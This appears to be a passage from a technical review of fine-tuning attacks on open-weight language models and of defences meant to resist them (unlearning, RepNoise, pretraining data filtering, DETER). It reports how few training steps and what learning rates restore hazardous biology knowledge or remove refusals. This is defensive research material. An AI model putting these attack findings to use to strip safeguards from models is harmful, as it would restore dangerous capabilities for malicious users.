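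The reply depends on defences that raise the attacker's cost to nearly that level, and the later SpecDef results fall far short of it. Suppose fine-tuning costs one ten-thousandth as much as the original training. If a defence makes it ten times as expensive, the attacker pays 0.1% of the training cost, still well below the reader's range for a state. Rosati and colleagues conclude much the same in their 2026 paper, where they say that even requiring a substantial training budget deters only attackers with little skill or money. They argue for SpecDef as a way to prevent accidents, such as a developer removing a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

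## Recovery in language models

Results on full fine-tuning apply to language models better than results on retraining an output head when both come from image classifiers. A language model's output layer scores every entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word fragments, and the model uses the same layer for every subject. Attackers rarely train that layer alone. They usually train all the weights, or add a small set of new ones throughout the network, so how much of the task they could recover with a frozen encoder matters less than how much training it takes to change the encoder.

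The blocked domain also differs, since for an image classifier it is a collection of pictures, while for a language model it is a body of knowledge, such as hazardous biology, or a behaviour, such as answering harmful requests. A model that refuses a request often still contains the information needed to answer it, so the attacker only has to undo the refusal, whereas a model that never learned the subject has to be trained on it.

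The recovery fraction and the step ratio still apply, with test scores in place of image accuracy.

### Relearning hazardous biology

In their 2026 paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues retrained models protected by ten earlier defences. Most were unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model, and only some were claimed to resist retraining. RMU steers the model's features for hazardous text towards a random vector, and RR disrupts those features in a similar way. GradDiff and the three NPO methods make hazardous text less probable. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise to stop harmful fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) instead removed the subject from the pretraining data.

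The attack used 1,020 multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP for training and another 255 for testing. Each run trained all the weights on batches of six questions for at most 510 steps, or three passes through the data, and ended early once accuracy passed 60%. The learning rates ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, above which training diverged.

The table gives the average number of steps over three runs and the accuracy at the end, for three of the five learning rates.

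| Defence | Accuracy before attack (%) | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 steps, 60.7% | 30 steps, 65.1% | 20 steps, 62.9% |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 steps, 60.7% | 33 steps, 63.5% | 23 steps, 62.1% |
| RR | 25.1 | 300 steps, 59.5% | 33 steps, 60.9% | 23 steps, 61.0% |
| RMU | 25.9 | 510 steps, 55.8% | 40 steps, 62.5% | 30 steps, 63.4% |
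| RepNoise | 32.5 | 510 steps, 46.8% | 40 steps, 62.9% | 30 steps, 62.7% |
| NPO | 28.2 | 510 steps, 50.6% | 66 steps, 61.3% | 40 steps, 61.6% |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | 510 steps, 49.9% | 63 steps, 60.7% | 40 steps, 62.9% |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5 | 510 steps, 45.6% | 73 steps, 60.5% | 43 steps, 62.6% |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | 510 steps, 44.4% | 223 steps, 57.4% | 70 steps, 61.6% |
| TAR | 29.0 | 510 steps, 30.7% | 126 steps, 60.9% | 66 steps, 63.8% |
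| Deep Ignorance | 40.8 | no result | no result | 510 steps, 47.6% |

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine defences with results stayed below 60% for all 510 steps. At $10^{-5}$, all nine passed 60% within an average of 70 steps, so TAR was not the only defence that seemed strong at a single low rate. (SpecDef made training diverge at every rate, although an attacker can undo it at linear cost.)

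The 60% threshold also makes the results at the lowest rate look better than they are. The undefended model scored only 48.2% before training, so RMU, NPO and SimNPO had already lost all their effect. RepNoise, NPO-SAM and GradDiff had recovery fractions between 0.85 and 0.91. Only TAR prevented most of the recovery at this rate, with a recovery fraction of 0.09.

When each model trains at its fastest rate, the undefended model passes 60% accuracy after 10 steps, ELM after 20 and TAR after 66. ELM therefore takes about 2 times as many steps as the undefended model and TAR about 7 times as many, with the other unlearning methods in between. These ratios are rough because the models appear to have been tested only every ten steps. Each run stopped once it passed 60%, so the final accuracies don't show how much further training could have raised them.

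Ten steps cover only sixty questions, too few to teach much biology, yet they raised the undefended model's score on unseen questions by nearly 13 points. Much of that gain probably came from learning how to answer questions of this type. The unlearned models may have recovered quickly for a similar reason: the facts were still in their weights, and a few hundred questions were enough to make the models use them. TAR's 66 steps cover about 400 questions, less than half of one pass through the training set.

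### Searching over attacks on refusals

A sweep over learning rates varies only one setting of one attack. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with nine methods and automatically searched 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, for a total of 360 attempts per model. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied.

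An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a damaged model can appear harmful but be of little use to anyone. In the search without this limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B reduced general accuracy from 59% to 18%.

Every model had a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller search that used 64 harmful examples, where Llama 3 reached 0.93 with 70 billion parameters and 0.83 with 8 billion.

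Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had defended and released. The only notable improvement came from TAR, which lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before the attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format.

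Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers. TAR reduced average harmfulness across the malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' general accuracy to 7–9%, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning Booster's settings against this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. A short run on mostly harmless data resembles a customer's accident more than a deliberate attack, so Booster's success applies to the safety regime.

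These tests cover refusals, which an attacker can remove without teaching the model anything, but not defences that try to remove the knowledge itself.

### Turning harmful features into noise

RepNoise was an early attempt to make harmful abilities hard to relearn after an attacker has the weights. Earlier safety training mostly changed what a model wrote and left its features for harmful text intact. RepNoise tries to scramble those features by minimizing

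$$L_{\text{harmless}} + a\,\text{MMD}(Z_{\text{harmful}}, \text{noise}) - b \log L_{\text{harmful}}.$$

$L_{\text{harmless}}$ and $L_{\text{harmful}}$ are the model's losses on harmless and harmful text, $Z_{\text{harmful}}$ is a set of its features for harmful text, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The noise is sampled from a normal distribution. Training applies the last two terms at every layer. NTL uses MMD to move target features away from source features, whereas RepNoise uses it to make target features resemble noise.

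Features that resemble the noise can still identify their inputs, because MMD only compares the whole collection of features with the noise. Suppose each feature is one number, with class A filling the negative half of a standard normal distribution and class B the positive half. Together the classes match the noise exactly, so MMD is zero, but a threshold at zero separates them without error.

A good deal of information seems to have survived in the features. Rosati and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's features to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. With the settings used for the main results, RepNoise lowered the classifiers' average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. An earlier version that put more weight on raising the harmful loss lowered accuracy more clearly, but resisted attacks less well.

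The defence nevertheless performed well in its original tests. The attacker trained Llama-2-7b-chat on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. The harmfulness score was the average probability that a classifier assigned to the "harmful" label for the model's answers to new questions. The undefended model scored 0.05 before the attack and between 0.47 and 0.74 after it, across three learning rates and either 1,000 or 10,000 training examples. With RepNoise, the score after the attack was between 0.08 and 0.13.

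The protection depended on the early layers. RepNoise worked about as well as before if the defender left the output layer unchanged and trained the rest. If the defender left the first ten layers unchanged, the attacked model scored 0.72 or 0.73, as though it had no defence. The noise term was also not enough without the term that raises the harmful loss. Scores after the attack were then between 0.74 and 0.77.

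RepNoise also resisted training on kinds of harm it had not been trained against, as long as they came from BeaverTails. In one test, the defender left five categories out of RepNoise's training, including violence and privacy violations, and the attacker then trained on them. The score stayed at 0.14 or below.

The defense failed against a different dataset. The attacker trained the same kind of defended model on 100 examples for 25 epochs, or about 50 steps. Harmfulness reached 0.06 with examples from BeaverTails, but 0.74 with questions from HEX-PHI, another collection of harmful requests. The topics overlapped heavily, although HEX-PHI has some categories that BeaverTails lacks and its questions are worded differently. The answers in the two sets also came from different models, so the questions may not explain the whole gap.

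Training the defence on 230 other HEX-PHI questions lowered the score to 0.01, so the method could block this attack when the defender had similar data. It did worse against toxic writing, where a model whose defence was trained on BeaverTails scored 0.63 after the mildest attack, compared with 0.40 for a model with no defence.

The results of the original tests also depended on the random seed. At the highest of the three learning rates, the defence lasted three epochs with one seed but failed after a single epoch with another. A higher learning rate also broke the defence.

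In their 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues retested the released RepNoise model and found it considerably weaker than the 2024 tests had suggested. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, more than 60% of its answers were harmful after an average of 63 steps, or fewer than 400 examples. The 2024 tests had reported a harmfulness score of 0.08 after 1,000 examples at the same rate. The discrepancy is large, even though the two tests used different measures of harmfulness and different training schedules. At $10^{-6}$, 9.8% of answers were harmful after 2,597 steps, but this is weak evidence of protection because even undefended Llama-2-7b-chat had barely changed at a rate ten times higher in the 2024 tests.

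### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and their co-authors instead pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For the filtered models, they built a list of keywords from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. The stricter filter discarded every document with two or more of the keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute, and scores on general tests did not noticeably fall.

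The attacker then trained on the same 24,453 documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by two versions of circuit breaking, the technique behind RR. Hazardous knowledge can also return by accident. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored it in the circuit-broken models but not in the filtered ones. This is expected if the filtered models lacked the facts, because unrelated text cannot supply them.

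That contrasts sharply with the relearning table, where the strictly filtered model passed 60% after an average of 126 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, which the table does not include. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific documents, while the attack in the table used questions from the same benchmark as the test. The 126 steps covered about 750 questions, so the model may have learned some of the missing biology from them or become better at choosing among four options.

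Some evidence supports the second explanation. Before any attack, the filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the test that does not show the answer options, but they scored higher on the multiple-choice version. Attacks that altered the models' internal features also raised scores only on the multiple-choice version, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Running the test without options after the 126-step attack would help settle the matter.

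The 10,000-step result is also limited because the attack used a single learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and a search might have found one that worked faster. And 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They argue that good training data may be harder to obtain than compute, and point out that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. It is unknown how useful a cheaper dataset would be to an attacker.

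Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. In separate tests, models pretrained without toxic text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a filter can remove most detailed scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no specialized knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

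Attacks without training can also restore suppressed behaviour, for instance by altering a model's internal features or supplying the missing information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the prompt attack, but none of the models withstood that attack combined with fine-tuning.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering leaves the model free to learn about the subject from whatever the filter misses. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added training against the subject while pretraining was still going on. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and first removed the most medical fifth of a large collection of educational web text. Then, after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the most strongly medical documents less probable. For plain gradient descent, the extra step would be

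$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{med}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{med}}$ is the loss on those documents, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign raises the loss.

To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of a model pretrained without filtering. For each defence, they searched for the learning rate and schedule that reached this loss with the fewest tokens, and the table gives that number in millions. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. The RMU column shows results for the filtered model with RMU applied after pretraining.

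| Parameters (millions) | Filtering | RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

At the largest model size, recovery took about twenty times as many tokens with DETER as with filtering alone, and fourteen times as many as with RMU. DETER had little effect on general text but did some damage to biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. Loss on biology answers was higher than without filtering by 0.59 for DETER, 0.44 for filtering alone and 1.13 for RMU.

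The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, but the trend rests on one pretraining run per size. Glarou and Jaggi used a lower suppression strength and heavier token filtering for the largest model than for the others. They do not claim that the trend would hold for larger models or hazardous subjects.

Every defence failed within a small attack budget. Undoing DETER took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. That is about twenty times as many as it took to undo filtering alone, but the improvement is less impressive given that filtering failed after only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

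This is consistent with the 300 million tokens that the larger filtered models withstood, because the two tests measure different things. The loss on medical papers is averaged over every word, including ordinary scientific prose, so a model can reduce it by picking up the papers' style before it learns much medicine. Answering WMDP questions, by contrast, requires knowing particular facts.

A longer attack, which for the two largest models used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining, was also evaluated on medical exam questions. At the end of it, DETER still did worse on them than the filtered model, but it had lost its lead over token filtering. The token ratio based on PubMed loss may therefore overstate DETER's lasting advantage over token filtering.

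The suppression step is simple gradient ascent, which had given little protection when researchers applied it to finished models. At the smallest model size, Glarou and Jaggi found that using it during pretraining balanced resistance and general performance better than the six alternatives they tried. They suggest that ordinary training keeps repairing useful abilities while the suppression steps counteract medical ones. Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining increased resistance further, but at the 521-million-parameter size it also harmed biology performance more.

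DETER's optimizer normally keeps separate running averages of past gradients for pretraining and for suppression. When the two shared their averages, the smallest model's loss on PubMed before the attack was 10.99 higher than without filtering, compared with 0.47 higher for separate averages. The larger increase makes the correct next token about 60,000 times less probable on average. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps, and the attacker needed 1.62 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, slightly fewer than the 1.66 times for separate averages. Sharing the averages also raised the loss on biology text by 25.6 instead of 0.57.
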